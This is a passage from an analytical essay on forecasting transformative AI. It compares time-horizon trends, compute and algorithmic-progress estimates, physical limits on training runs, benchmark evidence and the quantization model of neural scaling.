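Here γ is the exponent that relates horizon to effective compute, estimated at 0.454 from the two model families. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ must be constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7, and would take about 7.4 years instead of 3.7 to grow from two hours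 to one month.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If γ falls as compute rises, as the flattening weakly suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

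The model only partly solves the problem of two exponential trends. The Llama and Qwen results support its account of training compute, but it assumes that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. The equations leave out researchers, so they rule out AI speeding up its own development without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the model, they found that halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%. However, AI labour could grow much faster than human staff.

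There is some evidence that this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. Progress on Anthropic's capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If METR is right, capabilities can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, and the projected delays may be too long. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

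The model also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing horizon growth by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of physical compute leaves the contribution of algorithms. This comes to about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The estimate is too uncertain for predicting how far better software will reduce a compute requirement.

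### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Timing people is expensive, so some researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. They give each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and fit:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit stronger succeeds 73% of the time. Not every model has to attempt every task, and Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of the model-task combinations.

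The values of θ and b are arbitrary, because adding 10 to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore used METR's human completion times to convert difficulty into task length. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks 2.26 times as long, and the relationship accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of length. They could then estimate the length of untimed tasks, including programming problems and work from 44 occupations. On this scale, the 50% horizon doubled about every six months.

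They describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because METR's tasks set the conversion. The method also cannot estimate the difficulty of tasks that every model fails, because those failures show that a task is hard but not how hard. For the cybersecurity challenges, Liu and colleagues left these tasks out. Such tasks matter most for estimating how far AI still has to go.

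Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is similar, but assigns a difficulty to each benchmark instead of each task. Epoch's figures show the highest score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 17-point rise would equal 3.4 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.8 months. Others have used such indices to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version to estimate that the best available models could do 30- to 40-hour tasks.

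BRIDGE and Epoch AI's index both represent a model's ability as a single number. This works if models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at everything else. If developers focus on skills that benchmarks measure well, the index will rise faster than the model's usefulness in other work, and any time horizon inferred from it will be too long.

### Which horizon would be transformative

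A forecaster needs a threshold to turn any of these trends into a training requirement. METR chose month-long tasks, partly because the researcher Richard Ngo argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people at such tasks could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. METR also noted that new employees take about a month to become useful.

The AI Futures Project calls this a "nice round number", and its forecasters gave wide ranges for the horizon at which AI could match the best human programmers. One gave an 80% range of 16 to 4,000 hours. The ends of that range are eight doublings apart, which is 2.7 years if horizons double every four months, or a factor of about 190,000 in effective compute using the exponent from the Llama and Qwen models. Another forecaster's range extended to 1,200 years because he doubted that METR's tasks represent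 real work.

The essay also argues that the trend might steepen. People manage long projects by dividing them into stages and revising their plans, and a model that learned to do this might need few new skills for even longer projects. Going from one year to 100,000 years could then be easier than going from one second to one day, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases. If so, the choice of threshold would matter less than it would if the trend were a straight line.

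The required reliability depends on whether a person checks the work. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the argument that 50% success is very useful when a person can discard the failures, while autonomous commercial use needs between 95% and 99.9%. On the curve for o3, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so it would have to double nearly eight times to reach the current 50% horizon.

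Measured capability also depends on the kind of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study passed 30% on the messier half of the longer tasks, which METR considered closer to real work, but Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's real research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon for real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or 1/33 and 1/41 of what Epoch AI's index would predict.

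Part of this gap comes from whose working time the forecaster uses to measure task length. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. A model with a one-month horizon on METR's scale might therefore handle only tasks that take an experienced employee 9 to 33 hours. To handle a month of that employee's work, the model's horizon would need to double another two to four times.

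Even a reliable one-month horizon in software would not show what share of the economy's cognitive work AI could do. A forecaster who defines transformative AI by that share would need a separate horizon for each kind of work, and would again have to estimate requirements task by task.

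## Turning a requirement into a date and checking it against events

To turn a training requirement into a date, a forecaster has to project how much effective compute the largest training run will use each year. Cotra and Davidson both did this, but effective compute has grown much faster in the several years since than either of them projected.

### How fast effective compute grows

Effective training compute depends on how much developers spend on chips, how much computing speed a dollar buys, how long they use the chips for a single training run, and how efficient their algorithms are. These quantities multiply together, so their yearly growth factors do too.

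In his 2025 reassessment of Davidson's forecast, John Crox used Epoch AI's estimates that each year spending was growing about 2.5-fold and hardware was becoming about 35% more cost-effective. Epoch AI also found that notable training runs had become 20% longer each year since 2010. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.35 and 1.2 gives 4.05, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year.

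If "spending" means the full price of one training run, as in Epoch AI's 2023 model, it already includes the length of the run, so a forecaster who adds length as a separate factor counts it twice. A company's total budget is also a poor guide to its largest run. Crox later pointed out that, by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI about $400 million to train, while the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024.

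Some of this growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI thinks training runs are unlikely to last more than a year, because developers will want to start again with better algorithms. GPT-4's run may have taken about 100 days. If run length grew 20% a year from there, it would reach a full year in about seven years.

Algorithmic progress also needs growing inputs. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which technology improves as people put more resources into research, but improvements become harder to find. The model assumes that each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. For efficiency to triple each year, Crox had to assume that researchers and experimental compute together grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

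### Why the original forecasts were too late

Cotra's median in 2020 was 2053, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to about 2040. She attributed most of that revision to further thought and discussion, so it isn't much evidence of how well her forecast had matched events. Davidson's median in 2023 was 2043.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares these forecasts with the growth figures that Crox took from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander gets 10.7 by multiplying 3.0 for algorithms by 3.6 for physical compute, so 3.6 is both the forecast growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical compute alone. Crox's own summary gives growth of about 12-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. The difference between 10.7 and 12 hardly matters, because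 it changes the time needed to gain ten orders of magnitude by only about five months.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year. For their total to be 3.6, they must have expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year. Algorithms improved 2.3 times as fast as they expected, and physical compute grew 1.3 times as fast.

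If transformative AI requires 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a training run reaches the requirement in 2042. Correcting only the growth of physical compute moves the date to 2039, correcting only algorithmic progress moves it to 2034, and correcting both moves it to 2032.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and concludes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a forecast. But Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The new growth figures alone moved full automation in Davidson's online model from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox's overall estimate of 2030 is an average over several scenarios.

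Crox based the lower requirement on what AI could already do. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work in AI research and development, and estimated that they had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. He used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute. This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but the 2.5% is uncertain (he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible) and describes AI research, whereas Davidson's 10^36 is for all cognitive tasks. In Crox's conservative scenario, with 1% automated and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP and full automation takes until the mid-2030s.

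The data since 2020 therefore support Crox's correction to the growth rate much better than his correction to the requirement. Alexander notes that many people in the field now also expect 2030, but they have seen much of the same evidence, so their agreement is little further reason to believe that date.

Cotra had little evidence on which to base her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Software for solving a standard set of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster over 21 years, and an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of between 13 and 36 months.

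She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need advances in several areas at once. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, algorithms become 14 times as efficient over ten years. At the rate Hernandez and Brown found, they become about 180 times as efficient, and if efficiency triples every year, 59,000 times.

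Alexander explains the faster progress by saying that researchers had already found the most obvious improvements for matching AlexNet, an easy task, while the hardest tasks still left a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI had also criticised Hernandez and Brown's method because the result depends on the benchmark and performance level the researcher chooses.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. But she used a single rate instead of a range, so her doubts about the rate didn't affect her probabilities. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this criticism two years after her forecast, according to Alexander. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the median forecast in early 2026.

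### How fast algorithms are improving

Many recent estimates put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware.

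The agreement is encouraging, though the three figures don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's figure is an insider's guess, and the price of using a model can fall for reasons that don't make training cheaper.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, estimates much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Across models from 2023 to 2025, the post finds that the compute needed to catch up with an earlier model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The usual threefold figure comes from data on 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, while MIRI also includes later training, such as reinforcement learning.

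The faster rate also depends on which model reaches a level of performance first. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which both have a large effect on the result, may have reached their levels by using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. For example, if one developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some level and another reaches it a year later with 10^24 FLOP, the compute used has fallen by a factor of 40. But if the best algorithms of the first year could have reached that level with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the best algorithms have improved only threefold.

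The threefold rate is the better starting point for transformative AI, because nobody has reached that level yet and there is no inefficient first attempt to catch up with. A forecaster should still allow for faster progress, because estimates based on pretraining leave out methods that have recently improved AI a great deal. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate a 3.5-fold rate, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 37-fold.

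The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large difference when converting compute to an earlier year's algorithms. Suppose a 2025 training run used 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP, ten times *GATE*'s figure for the largest run at the start of that year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020, they were 3^5, or 243, times as efficient by 2025, so the run is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table gives the result for other rates.

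| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total gain, 2020 to 2025 | The run in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3-fold, as Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.7 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| 4-fold | 1,024 | 5 × 10^29 |
| 3-fold to 2023, then 16-fold | 6,900 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 3-fold to 2023, then 60-fold | 97,000 | 5 × 10^31 |

The compute estimate for the same physical run, expressed in 2020 terms, varies by more than four orders of magnitude across the rows. The estimate in the last row exceeds Cotra's median requirement of 10^31 FLOP for a short horizon. If that estimate were right, either the requirement was too low or a transformative model could already have existed in 2025.

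### Why one multiplier may be wrong

Epoch AI describes algorithmic progress with a curve that relates training compute to capability. A better algorithm shifts the curve left, because a model needs less compute to reach each level of capability. The size of this shift is the multiplier used to calculate effective compute.

This is exact only if the whole curve moves by the same factor. David Schneider-Joseph, who commented on Crox's work, gives the example of the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. It does much better than older designs at today's scale but worse in small models, so a researcher who compared only small models would conclude that it was a step backwards. Chen and colleagues' models that grow during training show a milder version of this, since the estimated saving rises with the amount of compute.

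A developer can adjust one model's settings until it trains more efficiently, but the same adjustments may not help the next model. Adding up all such gains would therefore overstate how much they reduce the compute needed to train a much larger model.

The gain also differs between tasks. Reinforcement learning on programming problems may improve programming as much as a huge increase in compute would, while barely improving a model's ability to judge a research plan. A forecaster with a compute requirement for each task could use a different rate of progress for each. Few such rates are available, so it makes sense to use the threefold average but widen the range for tasks unlike those researchers usually measure.

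Better algorithms can reduce the need for data as well as compute. Epoch AI attributed more than three quarters of algorithmic progress to better use of compute and the rest to better use of data. The improvements in data use may matter more for a task with very few examples, such as running a company for several years, and an estimate of effective compute could leave out most of their benefit.

### From a requirement to a year

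The next table shows when the largest run would reach some of the requirements estimated earlier, all of which assume 2020 algorithms. It starts from 10^29 FLOP in 2025, the rounded result for threefold progress. Tenfold growth is close to the recent rate. Threefold growth is slightly below what Cotra and Davidson expected, and would also result if physical compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the usual rate.

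| Requirement (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Tenfold growth a year | Threefold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^31 | Cotra, short horizon | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10^32 | Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2031 |
| 3 × 10^34 | Cotra, medium horizon | 2030 | 2036 |
| 10^36 | Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 2032 | 2040 |
| 10^38 | Cotra, long horizon | 2034 | 2044 |

Crox's lower requirement is based on 2022 algorithms, so it must be multiplied by nine to be comparable with the table. This gives about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which the largest run would reach in 2029 at tenfold growth.

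The faster compute grows, the less the requirement affects the date. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by one year if compute grows tenfold a year, and by about two years if it grows threefold. Cotra's short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, but the dates they imply are only seven years apart at tenfold growth. This supports Alexander's view that the choice between her estimates mattered less than the error in algorithmic progress. The dates are 15 years apart at threefold growth, so the requirement would matter a great deal again if growth slowed.

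Alexander also argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short horizon, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds, yet these models aren't transformative. This confuses a model's time horizon with the effective horizon length during training. A model that learned almost entirely from quick feedback might still become transformative if trained with enough compute. By the table's figures, nobody had used 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms by 2025.

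The starting point is also uncertain. There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute used for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster can extend the trend from older models, but can't check whether the largest run of 2026 is above or below it. If the true figure for 2025 was 5 × 10^25 physical FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26, every date in the faster column would be a year later.

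### Physical limits around 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 physical FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by then. Such a run would depend on developers being willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The table shows the largest run that each constraint would allow.

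| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the training run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint. It based its estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But by 2030, chips should be about four times as energy-efficient, training with lower-precision numbers should double the efficiency, and runs should last about three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about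 200 times as much as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

That is more than most single sites could supply, since Epoch AI expected the largest to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts. A developer could instead spread the run over several sites. Epoch AI estimated that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, and that the largest company might control a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run. This comes to about 8 gigawatts, which is enough, with little to spare. With three to five years' notice, a developer could also pay for new power stations.

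After power, Epoch AI expected chip production to limit training, mainly because factories can make only so much high-speed memory and package only so many chips. Its central estimate was that there would be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Delays also limit training, because a run consists of many steps that have to happen one after another, and each takes some minimum time. Processing more text in each step helps up to a point, beyond which adding chips barely shortens the run.

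These limits match the faster column in the previous table almost exactly until 2030. Going from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 physical FLOP in five years is 3.3-fold growth a year. With threefold algorithmic progress each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and reaches about 10^34 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is more than enough for Davidson's 20% of tasks, but only about a third of what Cotra's medium horizon requires.

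There is much less reason to expect tenfold growth a year after 2030. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the largest run would reach the equivalent of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2031, 10^36 in 2034 and 10^38 in 2038. Even these dates may be too early if slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

On the other hand, AI might improve its own software without much extra compute. In Crox's central scenario for Davidson's model, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, mostly through better algorithms. Developers would then meet the largest requirements in the table soon after the smaller ones. But this growth depends on AI that can already do most of the research. It could shorten the time between reaching 10^36 and 10^38 FLOP, but it can't explain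 how developers reach the first few orders of magnitude.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year for ten years, Cotra's long-horizon requirement of 10^38 FLOP in 2020 terms falls to about 1.7 × 10^33 physical FLOP. That is still well above the most compute that Epoch AI estimated a training run could use given its internal delays, so more power and chips would not be enough. Developers would also need faster connections between chips, larger training steps or several more years of better algorithms.

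### Checking Cotra's video game estimate

Most of these requirements are far beyond any training run so far. The exception is learning an unfamiliar video game, which Cotra estimated would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about the same amount of physical compute. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, GPT-4's effective compute was about 27 times Cotra's figure. At the measured growth rate, the largest training run passed her figure in about 2022.

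The closest public test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%, when the benchmark was released in March 2026. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

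A forecaster who turned Cotra's compute figure into a date would have expected models to learn games like these by about 2022. Four years later, models still failed at them almost completely. Training on text with that much effective compute didn't give models the ability that the same compute was supposed to produce when spent on games.

That doesn't make Cotra's estimate wrong. It assumed a model that had practised on a huge variety of games for millions of years of playing time, and GPT-4's developers did nothing like that. Her figure was also closer to a minimum than a best guess. She had in mind games that take people several hours to learn, and those in ARC-AGI-3 are probably shorter. A fair test would train a model on a large collection of games, using about as much compute as she estimated, and then test it on new ones. If that model failed, it would be strong evidence that her estimate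 was too low.

The rise from March to September is also hard to explain by compute alone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases only about threefold in six months. That could produce a large gain in score if scores rise steeply with compute, but developers may also have changed their training methods or given models more practice at similar tasks.

The score also depended heavily on the test harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The extra 37 percentage points required no additional training compute, so a forecaster who fitted a curve to the scores would get a very different compute requirement depending on the harness.

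Even GPT-6 Astra's success doesn't show how much compute the task needs. If training runs had kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4, a 2026 run would use about 10^27 physical FLOP, or roughly 10^30 in 2020 terms. That is about 50,000 times Cotra's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but most of it would have gone into the model's other abilities. The total would be an upper bound on the compute for learning games, and too high to show whether Cotra's estimate could have been enough.

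## Running both approaches on the same question

Both approaches estimate when a developer could first train a system able to do nearly all cognitive work, but their compute requirements are based on algorithms from different years. A forecaster has to convert the requirements to the same year's algorithms before comparing them with the compute available.

Davidson's best guess for the task-level answer is 10^36 FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms. *GATE* gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP for full automation, taken from Cotra's distribution.

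The loss-based method gives 2.6 × 10^32 FLOP with the re-estimated constants. Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula in 2022, so if algorithms improve threefold a year, the same run would take nine times as much compute with 2020 algorithms, or about 2.3 × 10^33 FLOP. Much of the uncertainty comes from the slowdown factor, which describes how much worse a human judge is than an ideal one. In the poll that Epoch AI used to set this factor, the 15th percentile was 9.84, which gives a requirement of about 3 × 10^37 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the 85th was 290, which gives about 2 × 10^29.

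The table uses the same starting point as before, 10^29 FLOP in 2025. Ranges are in brackets.

| Method | Requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Tenfold growth a year | Threefold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-level | 10^36 (10^33 to 10^41) | 2032 (2029 to 2037) | 2040 (2033 to 2050) |
| Loss-based | 2.3 × 10^33 (2 × 10^29 to 3 × 10^37) | 2029 (2025 to 2033) | 2034 (2026 to 2043) |

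The loss-based row applies to transformative AI only if a model that can write convincing scientific papers can also do nearly all other cognitive work. Its lowest compute requirement is too low, since the largest training run of 2025 would roughly have met it without producing such a model.

Both ranges cover about eight orders of magnitude, so the loss-based method is no more precise here, even though only one of its inputs varies. The central estimates differ by a factor of about 430. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, the loss-based requirement would be 9 × 10^35 FLOP, almost the same as Davidson's. Anyone who took that agreement as confirmation in 2023 would have relied partly on an error in fitting those constants.

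### How growth changes the size of the disagreement

The number of years between two compute requirements is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A factor of 430 is 2.6 orders of magnitude, which takes 2.6 years to cover if effective compute grows tenfold a year, 5.5 years if it grows threefold and 15 years if it grows 1.5-fold. If growth is tenfold until 2030 and threefold afterwards, the loss-based date stays at 2029 and the task-level date moves to 2034.

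*Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, reports that correcting the constants in one version of Epoch AI's model lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044. That is five years per order of magnitude, which would correspond to effective compute growing only about 1.6-fold a year. The model limits both spending and the total gain from better algorithms, so growth eventually slows, and small changes in the requirement then shift the date a great deal.

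In the interactive version, which gave a median of 2033 at the time, raising the required k-performance tenfold moved the median to 2057. Assuming judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. The compute requirement also depends on the fit. Convergence Analysis lists the constants obtained by keeping five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues had excluded. Using those constants in the earlier worked example lowers the requirement by another factor of about 30, to roughly 10^31 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

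### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

The two approaches describe the same AI models, so one might expect a list of task costs and a loss curve to fit together. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest how they could. They propose that a model learns a large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory makes three assumptions:

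- A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends on which quanta it has learned.
- Models learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger model knows what a smaller one knows and more.
- The frequency with which each quantum helps to predict text follows a power law, so a few help constantly and most help very rarely.

If the kth most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the loss above its floor is proportional to 1/n^α after a model has learned the n most common quanta. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, this excess loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent, α.

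In an invented example with α equal to 1, the most common skill helps with 61% of tokens, the next with 15% and the hundredth with 0.006%. Lacking a skill adds 1 nat of loss on each token that depends on it. Each skill takes up a million parameters, and the model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The hundredth skill comes up once in about 16,000 tokens, so a model needs 16 million tokens and 100 million parameters to learn the first hundred. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes about 10^16 FLOP.

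| Skills learned | Training FLOP | Remaining loss | Share removed by the next skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^10 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10 | 10^13 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 100 | 10^16 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10^19 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

After the first few skills, a thousand times more compute always cuts the loss to about a tenth, and the drop in loss from each new skill becomes too small to see. But a model trained with 10^16 FLOP completely lacks the 101st skill, while one trained with 3% more compute has it. The same list of skills produces both columns, with the compute column in effect a task-level forecast and the loss column an aggregate one.

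### Evidence for and against the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first trained small networks on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. But they learned the rarer subtasks sooner than expected, so the loss fell faster during training, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

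This experiment shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure. To see whether language has that structure, the researchers tested Pythia, a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode words). The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. This is consistent with most tokens depending on many quanta, but also with models learning gradually and there being no quanta. The sharp drops could be noise, since the researchers did not have several training runs at each size. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

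They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how the loss on each responded to changes in the model's parameters. One group, for instance, contained continuations of number sequences. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, within their stated uncertainty of at least 0.2. However, the same method gave −1.1 on the artificial data, where the true slope was −1.4, so the result for language only weakly supports the theory.

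The theory also predicts that the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). With the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues published for parameters, this gives 0.25 for data, fairly close to their 0.28. The re-estimated exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, but the theory would give 0.26 for data. So the correction that lowered the loss-based requirement also weakens this evidence for the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem: the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training steps, and the two exponents are equal. Equal exponents seem closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

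Later work supports the general idea more than the exact formula. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that researchers who divided a language model's loss by groups of examples found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Even so, a sudden gain on one task may come from several partly learned skills. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually learned useful internal features before suddenly mastering a whole task. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple models of training, discusses the related idea that ordinary training produces an S-shaped learning curve for each skill.

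Skills also depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for usually treating skills as independent. Other experiments have found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The quantization model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two in one formula, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

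### What this means for forecasts

Even if the quantization model is only roughly right, a forecaster can't tell from a smooth loss curve which ability comes next. In the example, learning the 101st skill lowers the loss by 0.00006 nats, whether that skill is a rule about commas or the ability to spot a flaw in an experiment. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That could work for arithmetic but would be much harder for managing a company, partly because so many skills contribute to it.

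The order in which a model learns skills also depends on its training data. If a developer collected enough examples to make the thousandth skill as common as the hundredth, a model could learn it with about 10^16 FLOP instead of 10^19, but its loss on ordinary text would barely change. A forecaster who tracked only that loss would miss the improvement, and one who used the original compute estimates for each skill would predict it far too late.

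Estimating the compute each task requires doesn't guarantee a smooth total either. If there were 1,000 equally common skills, a large enough model would have trained on 1,000 examples of each after about a million tokens, and its loss would fall suddenly as it learned them all at about the same time. Automation could jump in a similar way if many jobs need the same ability that AI lacks, such as learning from experience at work. Davidson and *GATE* draw smooth curves between a few estimated points, which assumes that the compute requirements of the tasks in between are spread out.

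A model's score on a single job can improve smoothly even while the model is unable to automate the job fully. If the job needs the 5th, 50th and 500th skills, the model's partial score will rise over a wide range of compute, but it can't do the whole job until it learns the 500th skill, at about 10^18 FLOP.

### Assumptions and early tests

The loss-based method has fewer steps than the task-level one, but its result depends more on each step. Sempere describes the method as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute because its result depends on the scaling law continuing to hold.

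Barnett and Besiroglu make a good case that forecasts based on biology are hard to test. Their own method predicts, for every level of compute, how much text a judge would need to tell a model's writing from a human's, from a tweet to a book. Researchers could test its predictions for blog posts long before any model reaches the level required for scientific papers. As of their 2023 paper, though, nobody had tested the method.

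Their complaint also applies more to Cotra's report than to task-level forecasting in general. A forecaster who fits a curve to a task can check the curve against the next model, as Chen and colleagues did with their set of 22 tasks.

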